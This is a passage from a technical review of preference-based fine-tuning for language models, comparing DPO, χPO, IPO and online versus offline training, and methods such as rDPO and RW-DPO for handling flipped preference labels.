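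These are worst cases, in which the learner chooses between two reward functions and ties break the wrong way. Standard RLHF with a KL penalty also fails in these cases. When the policies and rewards match, as they do here, RLHF with the same mistaken reward model returns exactly the DPO policy. Huang and colleagues therefore analyse a version of RLHF with a chi-squared penalty, which has a similar guarantee without the factor $B$. So a better penalty could improve both offline training and online training with a learned labeller, and still leave a gap between them.

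### More stable training on summaries

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on Reddit summaries, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates against a baseline, with standard errors over three runs in brackets.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% (1.3) | 55.8% (2.1) |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% (0.6) | 50.3% (0.8) |
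| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% (1.6) | 38.0% (0.7) |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% (1.6) | 14.7% (3.9) |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% (2.3) | 3.4% (1.5) |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% (0.8) | 0.5% (0.2) |

χPO is much harder to ruin by training for too long or with too weak a penalty. But its best result is only 0.7 percentage points above DPO's, well within the error. Some of its stability also comes simply from a stronger penalty, because at the same $\beta$ its policy stays much closer to the reference policy.

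The experiment includes no online run, so it doesn't measure how much of the gap χPO closes. Swamy and colleagues found an online advantage of 10 to 12 points on the same task, with different models and a different baseline. If the best DPO setting above is typical of a well-tuned offline run, preventing overoptimisation would close little of a gap that size. It would close more if the offline run had trained for too long.

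### When no reward explains the preferences

Single-policy coverage is enough only if a single reward explains people's preferences. Without that assumption there may be no best response, so Huang and colleagues use the *minimax winner*, the policy whose lowest win rate against any competitor is as high as possible.

They prove that no offline algorithm can reliably find such a policy from data that covers it well. For any number of comparisons, the learner has an average duality gap of at least $1/8$ on one of two possible problems. Some competitor therefore beats the learned policy with an average probability of at least 53%, even though the data covers a minimax winner with probability ratios of at most 2.

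For example, suppose the data compares only responses A and B, which people like equally, and a third response, C, never appears. C might tie with A and beat B 90% of the time, or it might tie with B and beat A 90% of the time. A is the safe choice in the first case and B in the second, but the data looks the same in both. Whatever mixture of A and B the learner gives, C wins at least 70% of the time in one of the two cases.

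Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards must do equally well against any third response. If preferences pooled from many raters form cycles, as Swamy and colleagues suspect, the model does not fit, and a guarantee based on covering one good policy no longer holds. The data must also cover the responses that could beat that policy. Huang and colleagues give an iterative version of χPO for this setting, which works well if the data cover, for every policy, an opponent that does nearly as well against it as its strongest opponent.

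### How the curvature of the loss matters

Besides changing the penalty, one can alter an offline objective by changing the loss. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) analyses methods that apply a loss to $h$, the change in the log-odds of the winner over the loser relative to a base policy. DPO uses the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-\beta h})$, and IPO uses a squared loss. Both use the reference policy as the base, while some other methods use a uniform distribution.

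Their result depends on the loss's *curvature*, which is how sharply it rises on either side of its minimum. With $\beta=1$ and a pair whose true reward difference is 7, a policy that puts the difference at 10 raises the expected logistic loss by only about 0.002, so training does little to correct it. Under the squared loss, being 3 away from its own target raises that loss by 9.

Suppose a policy's expected loss is $\tau$ above the minimum and the curvature is at least $c$. The mean squared error in $h$ on the data is then at most $2\tau/c$. Let $K$ be the factor by which the squared reward error can grow when we move from the data to the responses of the target policy $\pi^*$, and suppose $h$ always lies between $-H$ and $H$. Leaving out constants, and with $K$ at least 1, the bound is

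$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big]\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{K\tau}{c}}+e^{H}\,\frac{K\tau}{c}.$$

The effects of poor coverage and low curvature multiply, so a flat loss needs much more accurate training to make up for missing data. For the logistic loss, $c$ shrinks exponentially as $H$ grows, whereas the squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. The factor $e^H$ applies to both losses, so the guarantee for the squared loss is also useful only if $h$ stays small, which the loss encourages by setting a finite target for each pair.

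Agarwal and colleagues tested the logistic and squared losses on Reddit summaries with a 770-million-parameter T5 model, choosing $\beta$ from three values for each loss and using Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. The policies improved at a similar rate early on. Those trained with the logistic loss peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while those trained with the squared loss stayed near their peak. With the squared loss, the reference policy was a consistently better base than the uniform distribution.

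At the end of training, the average size of $h$ was about 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO. The corresponding curvatures, measured with respect to $\beta h$, were 0.00066 and 2.0. These figures fit the theory's account of the collapse, but the bound is almost uninformative for the DPO policy because it includes a factor of $e^{73}$, or about $5\times10^{31}$. Even for IPO, $e^{4.7}$ is about 110, which understates the factor because the theorem requires the largest possible $h$, not an average.

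The two bounds also measure distance from different target policies. For the logistic loss under Bradley-Terry preferences, $\pi^*$ is the optimal RLHF policy. Minimising the squared loss instead pushes reward differences towards values proportional to $2p-1$, where $p$ is the true preference probability, and it may be impossible to match those values for every pair. If three responses have Bradley-Terry rewards of 4, 2 and 0, $2p-1$ is 0.76 for each neighbouring pair and 0.96 for the outer pair, but the outer difference must equal the sum of the two neighbouring differences, which would be 1.52. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the preference model behind the squared loss is less realistic, and they prove a version of their theorem for classes that contain the target only approximately.

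On this evidence, the squared loss makes offline training more reliable, mostly by preventing a collapse late in training, but Tang and colleagues still found an advantage for online training when they used IPO.

### What no offline objective can supply

χPO's guarantee depends on how well the data covers the policy it is compared with. In the four-response example, the policy that always gives $a_0$ has a coverage constant of 2, so the bound on χPO's shortfall from that policy's reward of 0.5 shrinks as $n$ grows. The policy that always gives $a_1$, the best response, has a constant of $2n$. The factor $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}/n}$ is then $\sqrt2$ for every $n$, which is more than the whole range of rewards, so the bound guarantees nothing relative to this policy. No objective can determine which of $a_1$ and $a_2$ is better when neither appears in the data, so this limit isn't specific to χPO.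 Kim and colleagues' lower bound describes a limit of this kind.

An offline learner can still infer the reward of a response missing from the data by using features it shares with responses that are present. The constant $K$ in Agarwal and colleagues' bound accounts for this because it depends on reward errors and not directly on probabilities. Huang and colleagues' $C^\pi$ ignores these shared features, and they say their techniques don't seem able to exploit them. However, an offline learner can't find good responses whose rewards the existing comparisons leave undetermined.

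Fresh labels would quickly show which reward function is correct in the four-response example. Nearly half the pairs sampled from the failed DPO policy compare $a_0$ with $a_2$. The mistaken reward predicts that people prefer $a_2$ 62% of the time, but the true figure is 38%, so a few dozen judgements would probably reveal the error. Since only two reward functions are possible, ruling out one would also identify $a_1$ as the best response.

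χPO's caution would be a disadvantage at that point, because only about 5% of its pairs make the useful comparison, so it would need about nine times as many. Huang and colleagues remark on a related contrast with XPO, which reverses the sign of the pessimistic fine-tuning term and has online guarantees for general policy classes without assuming convexity.

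## On-policy sampling or the reward model: what controlled experiments separate

Comparisons of online and offline training usually change both the source of the responses and the source of the labels. Either change could explain why the online policy does better. To separate their effects, researchers have to change one and keep the other fixed.

### Known preferences and a KL budget

Much of the debate goes back to experiments by Tang and colleagues. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on human comparisons and treated its labels as the truth. They used this "golden" model to label the preferred response in every pair from four datasets: OpenAI's summary comparisons, Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and side-by-side votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They also used it to evaluate new responses, so they could measure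 how well each policy satisfied the preferences behind its training data.

The offline policies were trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online runs, Tang and colleagues first fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs. This model and the policies each had 770 million parameters. At each step, the current policy generated two responses to each prompt in the batch, and the smaller model labelled one as preferred. The offline and online runs both used the IPO loss and started from the same checkpoint.

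Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting policy, and didn't try to correct for the extra computation that online training needs. Because of overoptimisation, a policy's true win rate first rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point. If one run stops near its peak and another goes far past it, their final scores are a poor guide to the methods. Plotting the win rates of many checkpoints against KL avoids this problem.

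Every comparison was against a policy trained online with the golden model as its labeller. Online training did better than offline training on all four tasks, but the gap between their best win rates was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two.

### The same pairs in a different order

Tang and colleagues tested five explanations for the gap, starting with the idea that online training benefits from a wider range of responses. They saved every pair from an online run, with its learned label, and used the pairs as an offline dataset. Training on this dataset in its original order reproduces the online run, because each update uses the same pairs. In a random order, the policy still learns from the same responses and labels, but early in training it may train on responses from the end of the online run.

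The shuffled data gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where the shuffled run came much closer to the online one. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the samples don't have to come from exactly the current policy.

The shuffled dataset contained every label the learned labeller produced online. If those labels were enough to explain the online advantage, the shuffled run should have kept most of it.

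However, how much order matters depends on the loss and the size of the model. To test whether losses that contrast winners with losers caused the gap between online and offline training, Tang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the policy only on the winner of each pair. Online training still beat ordinary offline training on two of three tasks, but the shuffled run now matched the online run. When they returned to IPO with larger policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, the shuffled run moved closer to the online run on two of three tasks, while the gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed more slowly. Order therefore seems to matter most for small policies trained with a contrastive loss, and wider coverage may explain more of the gap in other cases.

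### Good classifiers that write worse responses

Another explanation for the gap was that the preference model classifies pairs more accurately than an offline policy does. Preference models did reach 70% to 90% accuracy on their training data, while offline policies peaked at about 70%. The preference model was also more accurate on samples from an online run, although its accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the dataset.

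A policy's accuracy at classifying preference pairs didn't predict the quality of the responses it wrote. Offline policies classified 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while online policies stayed below about 50% but wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, accuracy had little correlation with win rate. A policy can rank a pair correctly even when training has made both responses far less likely. For example, if the winner's log-probability falls by 5 and the loser's by 8, the winner becomes about 150 times less likely and the loser about 3,000 times less likely. The dataset's winning responses became less likely in every kind of run, with the steepest fall in the offline runs.

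None of the policies identified the better of two of its own samples significantly more often than chance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an optimal policy would always identify the better one, so all of these policies were probably far from optimal.

These findings suggest that making an offline policy a better classifier of the dataset won't improve its responses much. They don't rule out a benefit from an accurate labeller, because the experiment measured the policies' accuracy and didn't compare online runs with better and worse labellers.

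### Responses close to the starting policy

Tang and colleagues also tested whether poor responses in the dataset explained the gap between offline and online training. They sampled both responses in each pair from the final online policy, which had a high win rate, and used the golden model to label the winner. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting policy.

They regarded this as a failure of existing theory, which treats offline training as a one-step improvement on the policy that generated the data. But the offline objective also penalises departure from the starting policy, so its optimum doesn't have to match a data-generating policy that has moved far from that starting point.

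Other datasets paired responses from different stages of training. Pairs with one response from the starting policy and one from step 800 of an online run worked better than pairs with one from step 800 and one from step 4,000. Both datasets contained clear contrasts in quality, and the golden model labelled both, so the most likely reason is that only the first contained responses close to the starting policy.

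The original dataset was about as good as the best of these alternatives. This isn't surprising, because Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned the starting policy on both responses from every pair, which kept it close to the data. They concluded that on-policy sampling is fundamental to alignment, but added that an offline algorithm with a repeatedly updated dataset is effectively online.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, reached a more conditional conclusion at about the same time. Their reward model also learned from the preference data available to offline methods. PPO learned faster with fresher samples when the best response was the shortest possible, which the reference policy rarely wrote, but freshness made little difference when the best response was of average length. Fresher samples also helped on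 a more realistic chat task with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model.

### Refreshing the samples periodically

Later experiments gave more direct evidence on how fresh the samples need to be. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, researchers at Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied the number of steps between updates of the model that generates the responses. In the fully online runs, they updated this model at every step, while in the offline runs the starting model generated all the responses. Every run on a given task used the same labeller, so they differed mainly in how fresh the samples were.

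The experiments covered two tasks, mathematics and general chat. For mathematics, a program checked each final answer, and each training pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution. For chat, an existing reward model called Athene-RM-8B chose the best and worst of several responses. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests and scores on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o. The AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for response length.

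| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Refreshed every 5 steps | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Refreshed every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |

On mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing at every step. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts, and a full pass took 32 steps. Refreshing every 100 steps made those runs unstable, but refreshing every 5 or 10 steps captured most of the online advantage. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains on a whole group of responses, performed similarly to online DPO, so the advantage doesn't seem to depend on replacing DPO with reinforcement learning.

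The mathematics runs used no learned reward model. A checker supplied the labels in both the offline and the refreshed runs, yet the refreshed runs scored about five percentage points higher on Math500, so an online advantage doesn't require a separate reward model.

Part of this advantage may come from problems that the starting model almost never solves. A problem provides a training pair only if the model gives at least one correct and one incorrect solution. With eight attempts, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of producing a pair. If training raises its success rate to 20%, the chance rises to about 83%. Refreshed samples can therefore provide pairs for more of these problems than samples from the starting model.

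The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of freshness, because some runs updated the reference policy along with the model that generated the responses. The researchers also didn't compare the policies at equal KL. The chat experiment doesn't resolve the puzzle of shared data, because Athene-RM-8B was trained on preference information from elsewhere and added that information to every new sample.

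The same qualification applies to *SVSR* (2026), a method for training models to reason about images and text. It refreshes its DPO data periodically and has a separate teacher model judge the new samples. Any gain over a fixed dataset could come from the teacher's judgments as well as from fresher responses.

Frequent sampling also has drawbacks. In the mathematics runs, the policy's choice of each next token became much less varied during online and semi-online training. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how this can reinforce itself, because the policy then trains on its own increasingly similar responses. In the chat runs, responses tended to grow longer because the reward model tended to score longer ones higher.

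### When a model's own samples are worse training data

On-policy responses don't always help more than fixed ones. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, trained three models for two rounds of DPO. Each round used either responses from UltraFeedback or new samples from the model. An existing preference model, PairRM, labelled all the pairs from both sources. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

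| Responses used in each round | Llama-3 (8B) | Zephyr (7B) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Dataset | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Dataset, then dataset | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Dataset, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then dataset | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama-3 improved more with on-policy responses in every comparison. Phi-2 did better with the dataset, though its scores barely changed. The order mattered most for Zephyr, which reached 33.3% when it trained on the dataset before its own samples and 19.2% when it trained on its own samples both times.

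Sun and colleagues propose that a weak model first needs varied responses to learn what the labeller prefers, and later benefits more from high-quality ones. They tested this on Zephyr with a third set of pairs, sampled from Llama-3, whose responses were better but less varied than those in UltraFeedback. In the first round, the Llama-3 pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, about as much as its own samples did, while UltraFeedback raised it by 12.7. After a first round on UltraFeedback, more UltraFeedback data added 3.0 points, the Llama-3 samples 8.6 and Zephyr's own samples 12.5.

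In the second round, more than half of the on-policy advantage also appeared with responses from another model. Comparing only Zephyr's samples with the dataset would have made the whole advantage look like an effect of on-policy sampling.

They suggest a simple test for choosing between the two kinds of data. For each prompt, the labeller compares two on-policy responses with two from the dataset. If the on-policy responses win more than half of these comparisons, the developer should train on them. Across five models with three starting points each, following this rule led to the better data for DPO in 14 of 15 cases, although some of the differences were very small. The rule was less reliable with SLiC-HF, another preference loss. When it was used to choose on-policy data for Llama-3 after a round of training on the dataset, the win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7%.

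These results appear to conflict with those of Tajwar and colleagues, who found on-policy sampling most useful when the reference policy rarely gave the best responses. In their task, the policy could improve gradually because its samples usually included one slightly shorter than the rest. A weak chat model may be unable to improve gradually if its samples are all poor in the same way. The batch-size threshold in Kim and colleagues' theory suggests a similar limit.

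### Sampling for some prompts and not others

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, combine the two kinds of data prompt by prompt. Their method, MetaAPO, begins with ordinary DPO on the dataset, the order that worked best for Zephyr. It then measures how well the policy agrees with each recorded preference, using the log-likelihood that DPO maximises. A small network converts this score into a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and the policy generates new responses with probability $1-w$. If it does, a reward model picks the best and worst of eight, and the policy trains on both pairs with the loss

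$$w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{offline pair}}+(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{online pair}}.$$

If $w=0.8$, for example, the prompt has a 20% chance of being selected. If it is selected, its recorded pair counts four times as much as the new one. Every eight steps, the network adjusts its weights, lowering $w$ where the policy agrees more strongly with the new pairs than with the old ones.

This experiment closely resembles the puzzle of shared data, because Yang and colleagues fitted each reward model to the same UltraFeedback pairs that the offline methods used. They also started each reward model from the same checkpoint as the policy. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and ordinary win rates on Arena-Hard.

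| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3.1-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.3 | 18.5 | 34.1 | 48.5 |
| Offline DPO | 25.2 | 28.9 | 36.8 | 49.0 |
| Offline SimPO | 38.2 | 37.8 | 40.8 | 54.6 |
| Online DPO | 40.0 | 38.0 | 46.6 | 53.7 |
| MetaAPO | 43.2 | 43.9 | 47.7 | 58.4 |

MetaAPO generated new responses for about 58% of prompts and took about half as long as online DPO. Generating new responses for every prompt slightly lowered the Llama policy's win rates, to 42.0% on AlpacaEval and 40.2% on Arena-Hard. Giving old and new pairs equal weight reduced them further, to 37.7% and 39.2%. The weighting of old and new pairs therefore mattered at least as much as the number of new samples. The tables give no measure of variation between runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

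On AlpacaEval, switching from DPO to SimPO, an offline method that needs no reference policy, closed 88% of the gap between offline and online DPO for Llama and 40% for Qwen. On Arena-Hard, SimPO nearly matched online DPO for Llama and beat it for Qwen. An online method's advantage over offline DPO can therefore overstate the disadvantage of offline training, because some of the gap may come from the DPO loss.

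### What each experiment changed

The table below arranges the experiments by who wrote the responses and where the labels came from.

| Responses written by | Labels recorded in the dataset | Labeller fitted to the dataset | New labels from the true source or an outside model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models, or policies from other stages of training | Ordinary offline training | DP3O; the shuffled runs of Tang and colleagues | Strong responses in Tang and colleagues; dataset rounds in Sun and colleagues |
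| The starting policy, once | Narrow dataset of Swamy and colleagues | Online runs of Swamy and colleagues | Offline runs in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* |
| The current policy, in successive rounds or steps | Impossible, because new responses have no recorded labels | Online runs of Tang and colleagues, Tajwar and colleagues and Yang and colleagues | Kim and colleagues; on-policy rounds in Sun and colleagues; refreshed runs in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* |

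Most of the results are compatible because the studies changed different things. DP3O used only the dataset's responses and still narrowed the gap with iterative DPO, so a learned model can help without new responses. The mathematics runs at Meta used the same labeller throughout and varied how recently the policy had generated the responses. The only other possible change was to the reference policy. Fresh responses helped in these runs, so they can help without a learned model.

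The results of Swamy and colleagues and of Tang and colleagues come closest to contradicting each other. Swamy and colleagues gained 10 to 12 points by training on a single batch of responses with learned labels. In their shuffled runs, Tang and colleagues also trained on a fixed set of responses with learned labels, but they gained little on most tasks.

The most likely explanation is that the responses came from different policies. Swamy and colleagues sampled theirs from the starting policy, whereas most responses in the shuffled runs came from policies that had moved away from it. Tang and colleagues' dataset comparisons suggest that such distant responses are less useful. Swamy and colleagues' narrow-dataset experiment also suggests this, because online training from the starting policy only matched offline training when the offline pairs came from that policy too. Much of the original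 10 to 12 points therefore seems to have come from using the policy's own responses, and the reward model seems to have mattered because it could label them. This inference isn't certain, because GPT-4o labelled the narrow dataset, whereas people labelled the original one.

On-policy responses aren't enough either. They brought no improvement when Swamy and colleagues rewarded overlap with a hidden reference summary, and almost none for two-word summaries. These results are the best evidence that the labeller has to provide something the policy lacks. Shi and colleagues' results for limited policies and reward models also suggest that the labeller's contribution varies.

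Two comparisons are missing from these studies. The first would label refreshed samples with an implicit reward learned from the same dataset, providing on-policy responses without a separate reward model. The second would compare a learned labeller with the true source on equally fresh samples, with everything else the same. Tang and colleagues trained a policy with the golden labeller, but used that policy only as the opponent.

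### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The set-up of Tang and colleagues, with its golden preference model, could support a more decisive test. One starting checkpoint and one relabelled dataset would serve every run. The responses would come from one of three sources:

- the starting policy, sampled once;
- a completed online run, in shuffled order;
- the current policy, refreshed throughout training.

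Each set would receive labels from three labellers: the implicit reward of a policy trained offline on the dataset, an explicit reward model fitted to the same dataset, and the golden model. The nine runs would use the same loss, the same reference policy and the same number of distinct pairs. The researchers would compare the runs' best win rates and their win rates at equal KL, over several random seeds.

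If the explicit reward model helps because it labels more accurately, it should beat the implicit reward on responses from every source. If the freshness of the samples helps in itself, refreshed responses should win with all three labellers, including the implicit reward. If the benefit comes from a wider range of responses, the shuffled pairs should do about as well as the refreshed ones. If the dataset lacks necessary information about people's preferences, the golden labels should have their largest advantage on refreshed samples, where the policy has moved furthest from the original comparisons.

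The explanations could also interact. An explicit reward model might beat an implicit one only on refreshed samples, because only these contain enough unfamiliar wording to expose the weakness that Razin and colleagues found in implicit rewards. Testing the labeller and the sampling separately would miss this.

The researchers should repeat the nine runs on a task where judging is no easier than writing, such as the one that rewarded overlap with a hidden summary. If refreshed samples helped there with exact labels, the labeller would explain why Swamy and colleagues found no online advantage in their version. If refreshed samples still didn't help, the case that on-policy sampling helps in itself would be much weaker.

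## Wrong labels in offline and online training

In most of the experiments so far, the labels matched their source's preferences. But human labels contain mistakes, and some people may mislabel responses on purpose. Wrong labels harm both offline and online training, but a learned labeller adds a further risk because it can repeat the errors it learned from them on every new response.

### A loss for labels that may be wrong

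In the running example, a flip rate $\varepsilon$ of 10% lowers the recorded preference for A from 80% to 74%. The true reward difference is 1.386, but DPO fits the recorded preferences and learns a difference of $\ln(0.74/0.26)$, or 1.046.

The soft-label loss cDPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, allows for flips by giving the recorded loser a share $\varepsilon$ of the credit. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract that share instead of adding it, and call the result robust DPO (rDPO). If $m$ is the recorded winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, the two losses are

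$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Over many labels on this pair, A is the winner in 74% and B in 26%. Under cDPO, A's average target is $0.74\times0.9+0.26\times0.1=0.692$, which gives a difference of 0.81. This is further from the true difference than DPO's result, because the flipped labels had already moved A's recorded share towards 50% and cDPO moves it closer still. Under rDPO, each label gives its winner a weight of $0.9/0.8=1.125$ and its loser a weight of $-0.125$. A's average target is then $0.74\times1.125-0.26\times0.125=0.8$, which gives the true difference of 1.386.

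The last column below shows the odds that the fitted policy gives A if the reference policy gives each response half the time and $\beta=0.1$.

| Method | Fitted preference for A | Reward difference | Odds of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO without flips | 80% | 1.386 | about a million to 1 |
| DPO with flips | 74% | 1.046 | 35,000 to 1 |
| cDPO with flips | 69.2% | 0.810 | 3,300 to 1 |
| rDPO with flips | 80% | 1.386 | about a million to 1 |

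All of these policies give A almost every time. Random flips at a rate below 50% don't change which response is better, so with enough labels they act here much like a stronger KL penalty. They do more damage when there are more than two responses, because they shrink large reward differences more than small ones. A 10% flip rate turns a difference of 2 into 1.42 and a difference of 4 into 2.05. If three responses have rewards of 4, 2 and 0, the recorded preferences imply a difference of 1.42 between each adjacent pair, or 2.83 in total. Direct comparisons of the first and third responses imply a difference of only 2.05, so no reward function fits all three comparisons.

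Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the average rDPO loss over random flips equals the DPO loss on the unflipped labels, whatever the policy. They reject a more obvious correction, the likelihood of the recorded label,

$$-\log\big((1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big),$$

because its average differs from the clean DPO loss. But its minimum is still in the right place. In the example it fits best when $0.9p+0.1(1-p)=0.74$, which gives $p=0.8$.

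The choice between rDPO and the likelihood matters more when each pair has a single label. DPO pushes the two responses apart with a force proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, which fades as $m$ grows. Chowdhury and colleagues show that rDPO adds a constant $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to this force, which is 0.125 at a flip rate of 10% and 2 at 40%. Because this constant never fades, the reward differences of a network that can fit every label separately would grow even faster than under DPO. Their theory avoids this by limiting the size of the policy's parameters. The likelihood's force fades when $m$ is either very positive or very negative, so a label that strongly conflicts with the policy eventually has almost no effect on it.

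### How much information flips destroy

Even a perfect correction can't restore the information that flips remove. If $p$ is the true preference, the recorded one is $q=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p$, which responds to a change in the reward difference $\Delta$ only $1-2\varepsilon$ times as strongly as $p$ does. The Fisher information in one label becomes

$$I_\varepsilon(\Delta)=\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)^2\,[p(1-p)]^2}{q(1-q)}.$$

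For an evenly matched pair, $p$ and $q$ are both 50%, and the label carries a fraction $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ of the information it would carry without flips. That fraction is 64% at a flip rate of 0.1, 16% at 0.3 and 1% at 0.45.

Flipped labels remove a larger share of the information from one-sided pairs, because a few flips can outnumber the genuine votes for the worse response. At a flip rate of 10%, a label on the 80% pair keeps 53% of its information, while a label on a pair with a true difference of 4 keeps 11%. Estimating that difference with a standard error of 0.5 then takes about 2,030 labels, compared with 226 without flips.

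The guarantee for rDPO contains the same factor. It covers policies that are linear in $d$ fixed features, and it requires the sampled pairs to vary along every feature. If $V$ is the average true reward and $n$ the number of labels, then

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)=O\left(\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}}{\gamma\beta(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\right).$$

Here $\kappa$ measures how well the reference policy's responses cover those of every other policy, and $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the allowed reward differences. At a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, a developer needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels to keep the same guarantee as with no flipped labels, or about 6 times as many at a flip rate of 0.3 and 100 times at 0.45.

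### Disagreement is a poor guide to the flip rate

The guarantee assumes that the flip rate is known. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation. Guessing too low leaves some of the shrinkage in place, but guessing too high can be worse because the loss has no minimum if the assumed rate is higher than the recorded share of minority labels. In the running example, an assumed flip rate of 30% would make A's average target $(0.74-0.3)/0.4$, or 110%.

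The rate at which annotators disagree doesn't determine how many labels are wrong. In OpenAI's InstructGPT project, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If 84% of people preferred the better response in every pair and every record was correct, two labellers would agree with probability $0.84^2+0.16^2$, which is also about 73%. Their recorded labels would agree equally often if everyone had the same preferences and 16% of the records were flipped.

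Agreement of 73% is compatible with any flip rate from zero to 16%, if flips are random and equally common for all pairs. Asking the same person twice narrows the range somewhat, but people can also change their minds about a close comparison. Test questions with obvious answers measure errors directly, but only on easy pairs.

### Flips that depend on the pair

People probably don't make mistakes at the same rate on every pair. Suppose there are two kinds of pair, and 80% of judges prefer the better response in both. No labels are flipped for the first kind, but 20% are flipped for the second. The recorded labels then favor the better response 80% and 68% of the time. An rDPO loss set to the average flip rate of 10% adjusts these figures to 87.5% and 72.5%, which imply reward differences of 1.95 and 0.97. The true difference is 1.39 for both kinds.

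Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore give each comparison its own reliability weight $w$ between 0 and 1. Their method, RW-DPO, models the probability of the recorded label as

$$w\,\sigma(m)+(1-w)\,\sigma(-m).$$

A weight of $w = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, $w = ½$ makes the label irrelevant, and $w = 0$ reverses the label. Without constraints, the method could fit any label by adjusting its weight. A penalty therefore keeps $w$ at exactly 1 unless the policy clearly contradicts the label. Training alternates between updating the weights and updating the policy.

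Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the true preferences would misjudge whether a label was flipped with probability at least $1/(1+e^{|\Delta|})$, if flipped and correct labels were equally likely beforehand. This minimum is 20% for the pair in the running example. Identifying every flip in a dataset of $n$ comparisons requires reward differences of order $\ln n$. For 20,000 comparisons, that is about 10, a difference at which people choose the better response 99.995% of the time.

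Reversing a label is even harder to justify when flips are rarer. A label that goes against the majority preference is more likely to be a flip than a genuine minority opinion only if the majority is larger than $1-\varepsilon$, or 90% at a flip rate of 10%.

In simulations with linear rewards, pair-dependent flips were much harder to correct than random ones. The pair-dependent flips were tied to a feature unrelated to the true preference, so they also pulled the learned reward in a wrong direction. The table gives the average relative error in the reward's parameters over flip rates from 10% to 40%.

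| Method | Random flips | Pair-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.162 | 0.167 |
| DPO | 0.632 | 0.666 |
| rDPO | 0.406 | 0.556 |
| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 0.526 |

RW-DPO removed about 40% of DPO's error when flips were random and 21% when they depended on the pair. It detected flips best when they occurred only on pairs where at least 97% of people would agree, flagging 95% of the flips and less than 1% of the correct labels.

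Luo and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 20,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, with some labels flipped at random. Because the flips were random, the experiment doesn't test the case where the weights should matter most. The table gives win rates against DPO trained on the unflipped labels, judged by a reward model and averaged over three runs. PLC-DPO (Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's reward difference to estimate whether each pair is correctly labeled, flipped or tied, and mixes the losses for those three cases.

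| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
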